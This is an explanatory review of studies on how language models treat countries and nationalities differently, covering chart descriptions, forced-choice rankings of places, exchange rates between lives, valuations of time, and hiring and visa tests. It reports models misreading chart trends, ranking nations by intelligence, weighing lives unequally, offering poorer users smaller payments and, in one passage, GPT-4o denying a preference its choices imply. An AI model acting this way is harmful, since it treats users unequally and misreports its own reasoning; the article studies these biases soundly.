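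The chart of births is the most instructive because here the two countries' circumstances would, if anything, justify a more positive response for Chad. It shows the birth rate falling from about 50 per 1,000 people in 1800 to below 10 in 2000. For the Netherlands, GPT-4o-mini called this the mark of "a progressive society" and mentioned women's rights and education (rated 9). For Chad, it warned of "concerning implications for demographic stability and workforce sustainability" (rated 3). But a shrinking workforce is a worry for European countries, where families are small and the population is ageing. In Chad, women have many children and health services are overstretched, so most demographers would welcome a fall in births.

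The births result looks even less like reasoning from circumstances when compared with the population chart, because the verdict seems to have depended more on the country than on the trend. GPT-4o-mini treated a growing population as bad for Afghanistan and falling births as bad for Chad, yet it approved of growth in France and of falling births in the Netherlands.

Most of the charts were also wrong for the countries they were paired with, because the researchers took each chart from one country and attached it to 60. Chad's real birth rate is above 40 per 1,000. Another of GPT-4o-mini's responses puts foreign investment in Guinea-Bissau at almost $1.4 trillion a year, hundreds of times the size of the country's economy. The poverty chart for South Sudan starts in 1990, 21 years before the country became independent. A well-informed reader would have pointed out that something was wrong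 with these charts, but none of the printed responses does. This weakens the defence that the models were drawing on factual knowledge. The mismatches also limit what the experiment can establish about real use, where the chart and the country normally belong together.

### Is the more positive description more accurate?

Opinions about a trend have no ground truth, but the direction of a line does. Some of the printed responses disagree about it:

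| Model | Chart | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | National debt relative to output | Belgium: generally declining | Somalia: consistently high, no downward trend |
| Phi-3.5 | Number of hospitals | Japan: slight increase | Afghanistan: slight decrease |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Live births | Canada: significant increase | Guinea-Bissau: significant decline |

At least one of the two descriptions in each row must be wrong, whatever the countries' circumstances. Mahbub and colleagues selected these examples because the scores were far apart, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such errors occur. A count of misread lines by income group would be a better test than sentiment, because knowledge of a country cannot justify misreading a line.

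Islam (2025), one of the study's two lead researchers, points out in the thesis *Toward Trustworthy Automated Data Storytelling* that sentiment scores also miss selective emphasis, such as highlighting one country's recovery while leaving out another's. The scores also do little to explain why two texts differ. Islam's other example, that an economy can be called "fragile" or "resilient" without any change in sentiment, is less convincing because most raters would surely score "fragile" lower.

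### A flattering sentence in the prompt

Mahbub and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by adding one sentence to the prompt, which stated that the country was "working very hard" to improve whatever the chart measured. They took the idea partly from the 2023 work on GPT-2 and partly from Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou, who found in 2021 that phrases such as "hard-working" made a language model write less negatively about Muslims. The researchers added the sentence for all 60 countries and repeated the whole experiment:

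| Model | Pairs that differed before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.52% | 24.18% | −20.34 |
| Phi-3.5 | 28.25% | 20.06% | −8.19 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 26.50% | 20.34% | −6.16 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 16.10% | 13.16% | −2.94 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14.63% | 20.56% | +5.93 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 28.53% | 37.23% | +8.70 |

The sentence nearly halved the number for GPT-4o-mini but raised it for two of the six models. The researchers don't explain the increases. Perhaps the sentence raised some countries' scores more than others.

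Even the improvement for GPT-4o-mini may be an artifact of the scale. If flattery pushes most opinions up to 9 or 10, the differences between countries shrink because the scale stops at 10. A model that praised every country for every chart would pass this test perfectly, with no differing pairs, even though its summaries would be uninformative.

The printed examples illustrate the risk. With the extra sentence, GPT-4o-mini's response for Chad attributed the falling birth rate to better health care and education, and its score rose from 3 to 9. The new reading is arguably better. But LLaVA-NeXT's response for Guinea-Bissau changed from describing a decline in live births to describing an increase in live births "per 1,000 deaths", which is a different statistic. The new response was more positive and scored 10, but at least one of the two responses misdescribes what the chart measures.

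The sentence is also an unchecked claim about the country. A company that added it to every prompt would be vouching even for governments that had just cut their health budgets. Asking for a description of the data would make more sense than demanding a polarized opinion.

### Newer models

The same laboratory at York University in Canada published a follow-up in September 2026. *Same Chart, Different Story* (Rahman, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 820 charts to test 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are newer than any in the first study. The prompts varied the group of people instead of the country, for example from low-income to high-income people. The results therefore show whether labels still affect how newer models interpret a chart, but they do not replicate the findings on countries.

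In the first test, the researchers turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, after hiding the words for the group, and measured how far apart the two responses were. A score of 0 means the same meaning. In another test, they asked which of the two groups a chart was about. The charts contained no evidence either way, so the right answer was to abstain, which none of these five models ever did when the groups were low-income and high-income people:

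| Model | Distance between responses for low- and high-income people | Chose "low-income" for positive charts | Chose "low-income" for negative charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.20 | 56.3% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.17 | 77.4% | 40.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.03 | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.12 | 51.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o but did no better. Both assigned bad news to poor people far more often than good news. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite, and Claude 4 Sonnet and the Qwen model were close to even. The direction of the bias thus depends on the model. A model that does well on income can still do badly on other groups. Claude 4 Sonnet's distance was 0.03 for income but 0.25 for religion, the highest of the 12 models.

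The distances include the variation that would appear even between two responses to the same prompt. They also have no direction, so a distance of 0.20 doesn't mean that GPT-5 described high-income people more favourably. The choices between groups are better evidence on that point, though they come from a question that users seldom ask.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a remedy without flattery, which hides the group's name while a model reads the chart and notes the trends. The model then writes a version for each group from the same notes, and a final step compares the two versions and rewrites any difference that the chart doesn't support. For low- and high-income people, this cut the distance from 0.15 to 0.05 for GPT-4o and from 0.17 to 0.01 for Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the drop is automatic, because the procedure writes the two versions to match and then checks that they do.

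A similar procedure for countries could prevent errors such as the contradictory accounts of debt in Belgium and Somalia, because the model would determine whether the line rose or fell before it received the country's name. But if the final step removed every difference that the chart alone didn't support, it would also remove a justified warning that the same level of debt is riskier for Somalia.

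## ChatGPT's rankings of countries and cities

In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare pairs of places, with questions such as which country has smarter people. They gave it only the places' names, whereas the models in the chart experiments had data to describe. They sent it 20.3 million of these questions between March and May 2025 and ranked the places by its answers. Their title adapts "the male gaze", a term from feminist film criticism, to describe how training data, designers and owners shape a model's picture of the world.

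### From two answers to a ranking

One of the questions was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" A separate instruction told the model to reply with a name and nothing else, and added: "You have to pick one." The researchers then asked again with the countries in the opposite order, because in early tests the model had always picked the first country on some questions. Each pair of answers earned points as follows:

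| "Germany or Brazil?" | "Brazil or Germany?" | Germany's points | Brazil's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | +1 | −1 |
| Brazil | Brazil | −1 | +1 |
| Germany | Brazil | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | Germany | 0 | 0 |

A country's score is the sum of its points against the other 196 countries, so it can range from −196 to 196. Each pair of countries is queried twice, once in each order, which makes 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries for a single comparison such as "safer". Across 311 comparisons, countries accounted for about 12 million of the queries. The rest covered American and Brazilian states, American and British cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

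Kerche and colleagues had to ask about all 19,306 pairs of the 197 countries because they found that the model's choices were inconsistent. It might choose A over B and B over C, but then C over A. If its choices had been consistent, a standard sorting method could have ranked the countries from about 1,300 pairs.

The scores count wins regardless of margin, and the settings made slight preferences look strong. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random, to 0.1. This raises the probability of each answer to the tenth power before rescaling. A model that leaned 60 to 40 towards Germany would therefore answer "Germany" with a probability of 0.6¹⁰ ÷ (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰), or about 98%. Repeated queries gave the same answer 97% of the time, which shows that the choices were stable, but the preferences behind them could still have been weak.

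The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because it cost a twentieth as much as the larger GPT-4o and differed from it in only 3% of choices. However, they based the 3% figure on one question, about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly. Laws and surveys give a fairly clear order for that question, so the agreement is weak evidence that the models would also agree on questions such as which country has smellier people.

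### Smarter people, artsier people and better bread

On the map for "smarter", all high-income countries are in the top category, along with China, India and many other emerging economies. Most African countries are in the lowest category, and only Tunisia and South Africa are above the middle. Chad ranks last. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* reports that almost all low-income countries are at the bottom of this ranking.

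The model's answers on art and bread fit national income less well. France ranked first on both. Western Europe and much of the Americas ranked high on "artsy", while much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low on both questions. But every country on the Arabian Peninsula except Yemen is high-income, and so is Brunei, which the researchers mention among the lowest-ranked countries. Egypt, Nigeria and Ethiopia, all far poorer, were exceptions to Africa's low ranking on "artsy". Kerche and colleagues suspect that these rankings depend on how much English-language text about a country's culture is in a model's training data, and they point to China's middling rank for "artsy" despite its long artistic tradition.

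They did not test this. In a note, they explain that they left correlations with other measures for later papers and that their discussion is interpretive. The study therefore does not estimate how much national income matters after controlling for region and the volume of available text. The full rankings are public, so anyone could compare them with income per person while adjusting for continent and, say, the length of each country's Wikipedia article. The Gulf states would be especially informative because they are rich but not Western.

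Some rankings also have more evidence behind them than others. Germany has a much lower murder rate than Brazil, so ChatGPT is not necessarily biased if it picks Germany as the safer country. No comparable evidence could justify ranking 197 nations by how smart their people are. Many countries have school test results, but these reflect schooling, and the poorest countries seldom take part in the international tests.

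The same pattern appears within countries, where national income cannot be the cause. In Brazil, the model ranked São Paulo, the Federal District and Minas Gerais highest for "smarter", and poorer northern states such as Amazonas and Maranhão far lower. In London, New York and Rio, it tended to say that richer or whiter neighbourhoods had more beautiful people. The city rankings also cover lighter topics. According to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), Chicago ranked fifth of 91 American cities for food, but in the bottom ten for friendliness and 13th for smelliness.

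### When the model did not choose

About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. The refusals included "Neither" and "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". The model replied "Japan" when asked whether Australia or South Korea had better sushi.

Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions about people, such as who is uglier, more stupid, lazier or "sluttier". They were rarest for questions about whole societies, such as safety, corruption, political stability and work–life balance. Kerche and colleagues suspect this pattern comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. If so, the training left a gap, because the model often declined to rank nations by stupidity but still ranked them by how smart they were.

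A tie can mean that GPT-4o-mini declined to answer or that it picked the first-listed name both times, so the 16% is not a refusal rate. Calculating how often the model declined would require separate counts of the two.

### Five types of bias

Kerche and colleagues sort the patterns into five types:

| Type | What they think happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Places with more accessible text, mostly in English, do better | France comes first for "artsy" |
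| Pattern | The model repeats word pairings that are common in its training text | Rich countries rank as "smarter" |
| Averaging | The model condenses many sources into one widely accepted image | Iran comes first for poetry, thanks to Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | Familiar clichés fill the gap when there is no real measure | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", has the best "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something vague | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because of their venture capital |

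These are plausible guesses about causes, but a ranking alone can't establish any of them. Iran's poetry could equally be an example of pattern or trope bias. The researchers also attribute opposite results to scarce data. They suggest that Nigeria ranks high for musicians because a few stars such as Fela Kuti stand out against patchy coverage of the country, and that Western Sahara ranks last because its musicians have left few digital traces. Both explanations may be right, but if so, a country's rank can't be predicted from how little text exists about it.

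Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap and reflect their own interpretation. Researchers would need the training text to test them. If a model's developer has published that text, researchers could count how often "smart" appears near each country's name and check whether the counts predict the model's ranking better than the amount of text about each country does.

### Is the bias built in?

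Kerche and colleagues argue that bias is "not a correctable anomaly but an intrinsic feature of generative ...". Language models learn from text, and for centuries rich countries produced most of the world's books, maps and newspapers. More data or better fairness measures wouldn't change that history, so they expect models to keep favouring the best-documented places.

The history is hard to dispute, but it doesn't determine how a model will answer. Developers train models further after they have learned from text, and the refusals in the study suggest that this training can change answers a good deal. The study audited essentially one model over three months, so it could not rule out that some kind of training would remove the pattern. Kerche and colleagues do accept that some measures would reduce the harm, and they recommend, for example, paying to digitise neglected local archives and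 requiring companies to report performance and refusals by place.

An older experiment partly supports both sides. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), Manvi, Khanna and colleagues asked five models, all now obsolete, to rate about 2,000 populated places from 0.0 to 9.9. Each prompt gave a place's coordinates, address and surroundings. The ratings were often good on factual topics. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings for infant mortality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the real figures, where 1 would mean the same order.

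The models then rated how likable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working the residents were. Manvi and colleagues argue that an unbiased model would rate all places alike, give random ratings or refuse. They measured departures from this with a bias score:

bias score = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and the local infant survival rate, which stands in for living conditions. MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of prompts that the model answered. If ρ is 0.6, MAD is 1.0 and the model answers every prompt, the score is 0.6 × 1.0 × 1² = 0.6. If the model refuses half the prompts, the score falls to 0.6 × 1.0 × 0.5² = 0.15. If it answers every prompt but MAD is only 0.1, the score is 0.06.

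The score combines whether a model favours better-off places, how much its ratings differ and how often it gives them. You can't tell from a low score which of the three kept it low. A model that refused half the time could get a low score even if every answer it gave insulted poor places.

Average scores over the five topics ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.54 for Gemini Pro. All these models learned from large amounts of text biased towards rich countries, so the sixfold difference suggests that developers have considerable control over a model's output about poor places.

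The associations behind a model's ratings may be harder to control than the ratings themselves. For the two OpenAI models, Manvi and colleagues could see the probability of each possible first digit of a rating, and used these probabilities to calculate an average instead of taking only the most likely answer. With these averages, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's ratings and infant survival rose from 0.22 to 0.59 for intelligence and from 0.10 to 0.55 for morality. Some differences between places were tiny, but they still tended to favour places with better living conditions.

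A forced choice can turn tiny differences in a model's ratings into a complete ranking. A model that rated every rich country 5.1 and every poor one 5.0 would have a bias score of at most 0.05, but if its choices between pairs followed those ratings, it would choose every rich country over every poor one. The maps in the Oxford study could therefore come from a model with strong prejudices or from one with very slight leanings.

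Manvi and colleagues did more than the Oxford study to look for an explanation. They found that infant survival predicted the ratings better than population density, night-time light or the share of built-up land did. But they compared these measures one at a time and did not separate the effect of living conditions from that of region. Since infant survival also varies within countries, their result is also about local conditions and only indirectly about national income.

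### Does later training reduce the problem?

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ten models on 100 questions that give no good reason to prefer one country's people or institutions. One asks whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the United Kingdom, and wants a single word in reply. The score is the share of questions on which the model named a side, multiplied by ten:

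| Model | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 | 7.8 | Claude 3 Opus | 3.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.9 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.0 | Mistral 7B | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.5 |

The newer model has the lower score in each of the three commercial families, which fits the idea that later training helps. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but the other two could be. Each model was asked only 100 questions, once each, so Claude's drop from 3.2 to 2.5 means that the newer model named a side just seven fewer times. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, doesn't fit the trend, because it scored far lower than the newer Llama 3.

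More importantly, the score ignores which side the model chose. A model that answered every question at random would score 10, the worst possible result, despite favouring neither side. A model that declined three-quarters of the questions and chose the richer country in the rest would score 2.5, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results show that some models declined questions with no good answer more often than other models did, but not whether any of them favoured rich countries.

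The paper places the effects of training outside its scope, but its conclusion attributes the differences partly to training. Its tests date from July to September 2024, so they are limited evidence about current models. In the chart experiments, however, GPT-5 assigned bad news to low-income people about as often as GPT-4o did, which is a reason for caution about assuming that newer models have improved.

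### Judging places by their appearance

A country's name evokes its reputation, so it helps to know how models judge places from photographs. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 3,000 street-view photographs from around the world to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model described every photograph eight times, once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions.

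The neutral descriptions were closest in meaning to those written from a European or North American viewpoint, with an average distance of 0.134, compared with 0.174 for the other six viewpoints. When the models scored the streets instead of describing them, changing the viewpoint affected wealth and safety scores most and beauty scores much less. A model asked how safe a street looks therefore tends to answer more like its idea of a Western visitor than its idea of a local. The prompts and descriptions were all in English, which may partly explain this.

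The neutral descriptions were also more positive overall about streets in the Global North, whose six regions were all among the 11 most positively described of the 20 in the study. But the top ten were evenly split between North and South, and they included Middle Africa. That region contains Chad, which GPT-4o-mini ranked last for smart people. The street descriptions came from newer models and a different task, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to expect one ranking to predict another.

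Zhao and colleagues did not analyse national income. Some of the same researchers came closer to it in a study that concealed the names of real cities. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, gave ten fairly small open models anonymous statistics, such as a city's built-up area or tree height, and asked how typical each was of what people mean by a city. Philadelphia and San Antonio came out as the most typical. Liu and colleagues then adjusted the results, leaving out measures of size, for differences between the cities:

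| Lead over the global midpoint, in percentile points | Europe | Northern America |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +14.1 | +10.3 |
| Adjusted for population, built-up area and density | +10.2 | +1.5 |
| Also adjusted for human development | +4.2 | −2.3 |

Size and density account for most of North America's lead, while development accounts for more of Europe's. The development index combines income with schooling and life expectancy, so even this analysis doesn't isolate income. It does show that an unadjusted gap between regions can be misleading, and the Oxford rankings have no comparable adjustment.

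### What a forced choice can show

OpenAI objected to the Oxford study on other grounds. A spokesperson told Axios that research using forced choices and older models doesn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. The statement gave no figures, but the objection has some merit. Kerche and colleagues had to forbid explanations because ChatGPT otherwise tends to hedge, and they sent their queries through OpenAI's developer interface, not the chat window most people use.

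Whether ChatGPT answers a question can depend heavily on the format. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the chatbot mostly refused when asked directly for its political opinions, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered about 80% of the time when they had to pick a multiple-choice option. A person who asks ChatGPT whether Germans or Brazilians are smarter may likewise get a refusal or a short lecture on the limits of intelligence tests. The Oxford rankings show which place the model associates more strongly with a word, but not how often users receive that comparison.

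ChatGPT can favor high-income countries even when it qualifies its answer. When Kerche and colleagues asked it in the ordinary way for the best country in the world, it discussed several criteria instead of naming a winner, but all the countries it mentioned were high-income and most were Western. Forced choices also occur outside research. A company's software may ask a model to return exactly one travel destination or one site for a new office, so nobody sees the qualifications.

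In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. When the requests came one at a time, every model approved all of them, whatever the requester's country. When the models could help only one of two people, they showed clear preferences. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, while two small open models favoured people from the Global North.

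AlDahoul and colleagues used a list that places rich countries such as Qatar and Singapore in the Global South, so they could compare people from different regions whose countries had similar incomes. The three large models showed little or no preference for the South in those comparisons, whereas they strongly favoured people from low-income countries. National income seems to have affected their choices more than region did, but in the opposite direction from the ranking for "smarter". A model can associate poor countries with less intelligence and still favour their people when asked who needs help.

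## How models weigh people of different nationalities

In most experiments so far, models have favored richer countries. The best-known result favoring poorer countries comes from choices about whose lives to save. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, then calculated how much of one outcome a model would give up for another.

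Their chart shows the relative value GPT-4o placed on lives in 11 countries. From most to least valued, the countries were Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. One Japanese life counted for as much as about ten American lives, and readers of the chart have estimated that one Nigerian life counted for as much as around twenty.

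This order follows the World Bank's income groups exactly, with three lower-middle-income countries at the top, then two upper-middle-income ones, then six high-income ones. But 11 countries are too few to establish that income is the reason. Five of the bottom six are Western, so a model that undervalued Westerners would produce nearly the same chart. Adding Qatar and Ukraine would have helped separate the two explanations. The chart also includes no low-income country.

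### From paired choices to an exchange rate

Each prompt described two "observations about the state of the world", such as a number of people in some country being saved from a terminal illness. The model had to say which implied state of the world it would prefer, and could answer only "A" or "B".

In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They used both orders because an indifferent model often picks the same letter every time, and averaging over the two orders turns this into a 50–50 split. For example, when choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked option A whichever came first. It always picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000.

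The researchers then gave each outcome a score, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root gives 84%. A program adjusts all the scores and spreads until the predicted probabilities match the model's choices as closely as possible.

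For lives, one more step is necessary, because the outcomes involve different numbers of people. The researchers fitted a curve to each country's scores:

score for saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

The slope a measures how much the score rises with the number of people saved, and b is the score for saving one person. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of people in one country who must be saved to get the same score as saving one person in the other.

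Suppose a model saves one person in country X over one person in country Y 17 times out of 20, and the square root in the first formula is 1. The scores then differ by about 1. If both countries have the same slope, one life in X is worth e^(1/a) lives in Y:

| Slope a | How often the model would save two people in Y over one in Y | Lives in Y worth one life in X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 2.7 |
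| 0.5 | 64% | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 57% | 55 |

These three invented models favour X equally often when one life is at stake on each side. Their exchange rates still differ twentyfold, because the model in the last row barely distinguishes between saving one person and saving two. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of people saved. The chart for GPT-4o shows the exchange rates without the slopes, so readers can't tell how much each factor contributed.

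Across 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, GPT-4o's fitted scores correctly predicted 92.0% of choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The scores also changed little when the researchers translated the prompts, added typing errors or put the questions after long passages of computer code. The scores are therefore not just noise, but a model can rank such different outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent about the relative value of lives in Italy and France.

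### When the prompt said who would die

A person who reads that a stranger has recovered from an illness may take it as news, not as a decision that leaves someone else to die. One critic suspected that GPT-4o was likewise judging which news was better. The critic reran the experiment with the researchers' own code, then ran a version in which each option stated how many people from one country would survive and how many from the other would die.

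| Value of a life (Japan = 1) | Original prompt | Prompt that stated the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Nigeria ÷ United States | 11.7 | 2.0 |

The three countries stayed in the same order, but the ratio between Nigeria and the United States fell from about 12:1 to 2:1. Even with the original prompt, the rerun valued one Japanese life at about six American lives, compared with roughly ten in the paper. The direction of the gap seems more reliable than its size. Spelling out the deaths may also have made GPT-4o give more weight to the numbers, which would shrink the exchange rates even if its preference between countries stayed the same.

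The critic also argued that a preference about news is not necessarily a bias. News that someone in Nigeria recovered from malaria is surprising because of the recovery, while the same news about someone in the United States is surprising because they had malaria at all, which could mean an outbreak. A sensible reader might prefer the Nigerian news without thinking that Nigerian lives matter more.

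Mazeika confirmed that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world, but said the malaria example didn't apply because the experiment mentioned only "terminal illness", which exists everywhere. This answers the malaria example well, but it doesn't explain the result of the rerun. If GPT-4o had already understood that saving one group meant losing the other, stating the deaths should have made little difference. Mazeika thought the words "who would otherwise die" had already made this clear. The critic answered that the published chart appeared to come from a version without those words, and the discussion ended with the point unresolved.

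Mazeika also stated that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and that the paper would soon include those results. The version published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, doesn't include them. If the statement is right, the original rates are weak evidence of how a model would behave after reasoning about a decision.

Reasoning does not reliably reduce national bias, though. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) examined the advice that models give on decisions such as choosing a university or moving abroad. Asking the models to reason step by step often made the bias worse in languages other than English.

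### Newer models and other settings

In October 2025, a blogger used a similar method to test newer models. The results most relevant to nationality are about immigrants to the United States. GPT-5's choices implied that most groups of immigrants were worth two to three times as much as native-born Americans, while those of DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, implied that native-born Americans were worth more than four times as much as skilled immigrants. These figures don't measure the effect of national income, since immigrants may come from rich or poor countries.

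The wording of a category can greatly change how a model values it. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable category, over 40 times as valuable as native-born Americans, and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable. Both labels describe the same people, so the model must have been responding largely to the labels' tone. Country names also carry associations, which GPT-4o's exchange rates may partly reflect.

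*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether such results hold when the task changes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between pairs of outcomes, either with no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Unlike GPT-4o in the original experiment, they could reason at some length before choosing. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions.

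The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between the five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but their relative values changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's rates, because it covers all pairs, including ones about money and animals, and is a ratio of scores rather than of numbers of lives. It is still a good reason not to quote a single rate as a fixed property of a model.

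The order of the human-life outcomes was more stable across tasks for some models than for others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest correlation between any two tasks was 0.96, but for Alibaba's Qwen3 it was 0.42. Two auditors who tested Qwen3 with different kinds of task could easily reach different conclusions.

Trhlik and colleagues also repeated a small part of the Oxford study of ChatGPT's rankings, using 15 countries and questions such as which country has better "vibes". On the subjective questions, Claude, Qwen3 and the French model Mistral Small 4 leaned towards the Global South overall. All five models moved towards the North when the prompt stated no purpose, as in the Oxford study. Favouring poorer countries is therefore not limited to GPT-4o or to questions about life and death. An audit that uses only prompts with no stated purpose may also overstate how much a model favours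 rich countries.

### The price of an hour's wait

When models put a price on people's time, the results again follow the usual direction. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They varied only the user's country, covering all 193 members of the United Nations, and the offer, which rose from $1 to $25 in small steps. For each country, they estimated the offer at which the model switched from advising the user to refuse to advising them to accept.

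| Model | Average for Africa | Average for Europe | Variation explained by average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% |

The last column shows how much of the variation between countries a linear relationship with average household income or consumption explains, across the 113 countries with data. The DeepSeek and GLM results are among the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model's treatment of users varies with national income. Both models' answers also changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt. GLM's gap may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers recorded any figure below $1 as $1.

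The other three models were much less consistent. With one of the three prompt wordings, Mistral gave the maximum of $25 for every country, and Claude gave it for most of them. The averages for these two models therefore depend heavily on which wordings the researchers chose.

He and colleagues take no position on whether the differences are unfair. Economists often value an hour by the wages a person could have earned in it, which would justify a lower figure where wages are lower. This is reasonable if a plumber in Kampala is offering a local customer a discount for arriving late. It is much harder to defend if an airline delays a Ugandan and a German on the same flight and each has an AI assistant that negotiates compensation. If the assistants settle for $1.10 for the Ugandan and $6.30 for the German, the airline saves money at the poorer passenger's expense.

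Adjusting for income changes which regions do badly. The researchers fitted a line relating each model's figures to economic output per person, corrected for local prices, and counted the countries above it. On average, 53% of African countries and 52% of European ones were above the line, compared with 28% in Asia and 24% in South America. Claude's tendency to answer $25 under one wording inflates the African figure. The line is also fitted to the models' own answers, so it can show that they treat South America less generously than Africa at the same level of output, but not what the right payment would be.

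### Job and visa applicants

Tests of hiring often compare ethnic groups instead of nationalities. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) summarises two earlier tests that reached opposite results. In one, GPT-4 rated identical CVs differently depending on the ethnicity that the name suggested, and African Americans and Moroccans were among the groups disadvantaged. In the other, which used a different set of decisions, Claude 2 favoured minorities, including African Americans. Both models are long out of date, but the results suggest that bias in decisions may not always have the same direction.

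*Beyond the Name* (2026) tested models on CVs with names and other identifying details removed. The models could often still infer a candidate's ethnic background from the remaining text, but this had no detectable effect on their screening decisions. When they scored candidates out of 100, any common difference between minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts was below 0.13 points. When they chose a shortlist, most models included every candidate.

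Choices between two candidates were less reassuring because they depended heavily on the order of the options and on the model being forced to pick one. The requests for academic help described earlier showed a similar contrast between single and paired decisions.

Each format fits a different situation. The scores matter to an employer who interviews everyone above a passing score, while the choice matters to one who has a single vacancy and two finalists. A tiny difference in scores could also matter to an employer who interviews only the highest-scoring candidates. *Beyond the Name* tested for this, but the results were too uncertain to be useful, and the order of the ethnic groups varied from model to model.

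*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) comes closer to testing nationality, using a discrete choice experiment on immigration decisions. The model chooses between fictional applicants who differ in several traits at once, and a statistical analysis estimates the weight of each trait. Country of origin and gender had the least influence of the traits tested, and most countries had no statistically significant effect. The paper still reports some favouritism towards more privileged groups.

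Finding no statistically significant effect for individual countries is weak evidence that nationality made no difference. The more countries an experiment includes, the fewer choices involve each one, so the experiment can easily miss a moderate effect. Grouping the countries by income would provide more data per group and test the effect of national income directly.

The researchers also interviewed GPT-3.5, which answered that country of origin generally matters less than education, skills and the reason for applying. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model weighs nationality. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, even though its choices imply that it does.

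None of these hiring and immigration results shows whether a model treats applicants from poorer countries worse because those countries are poor. A more direct test would change only the applicant's nationality and the country of their degree, each separately. An employer may have a legitimate reason to ask whether a foreign degree meets local requirements, but that reason doesn't apply to an applicant from Niger who studied in France. The test would also need rich and poor countries from the same region.

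### Scoring a gap that favours poorer countries

A fairness measure that counted only the gaps that disadvantage poorer countries would give GPT-4o's exchange rates a perfect score, even though they imply that a dying American matters less than a dying Nigerian. It would also reward developers for overcorrecting, because favouring poor countries would never lower a model's score.

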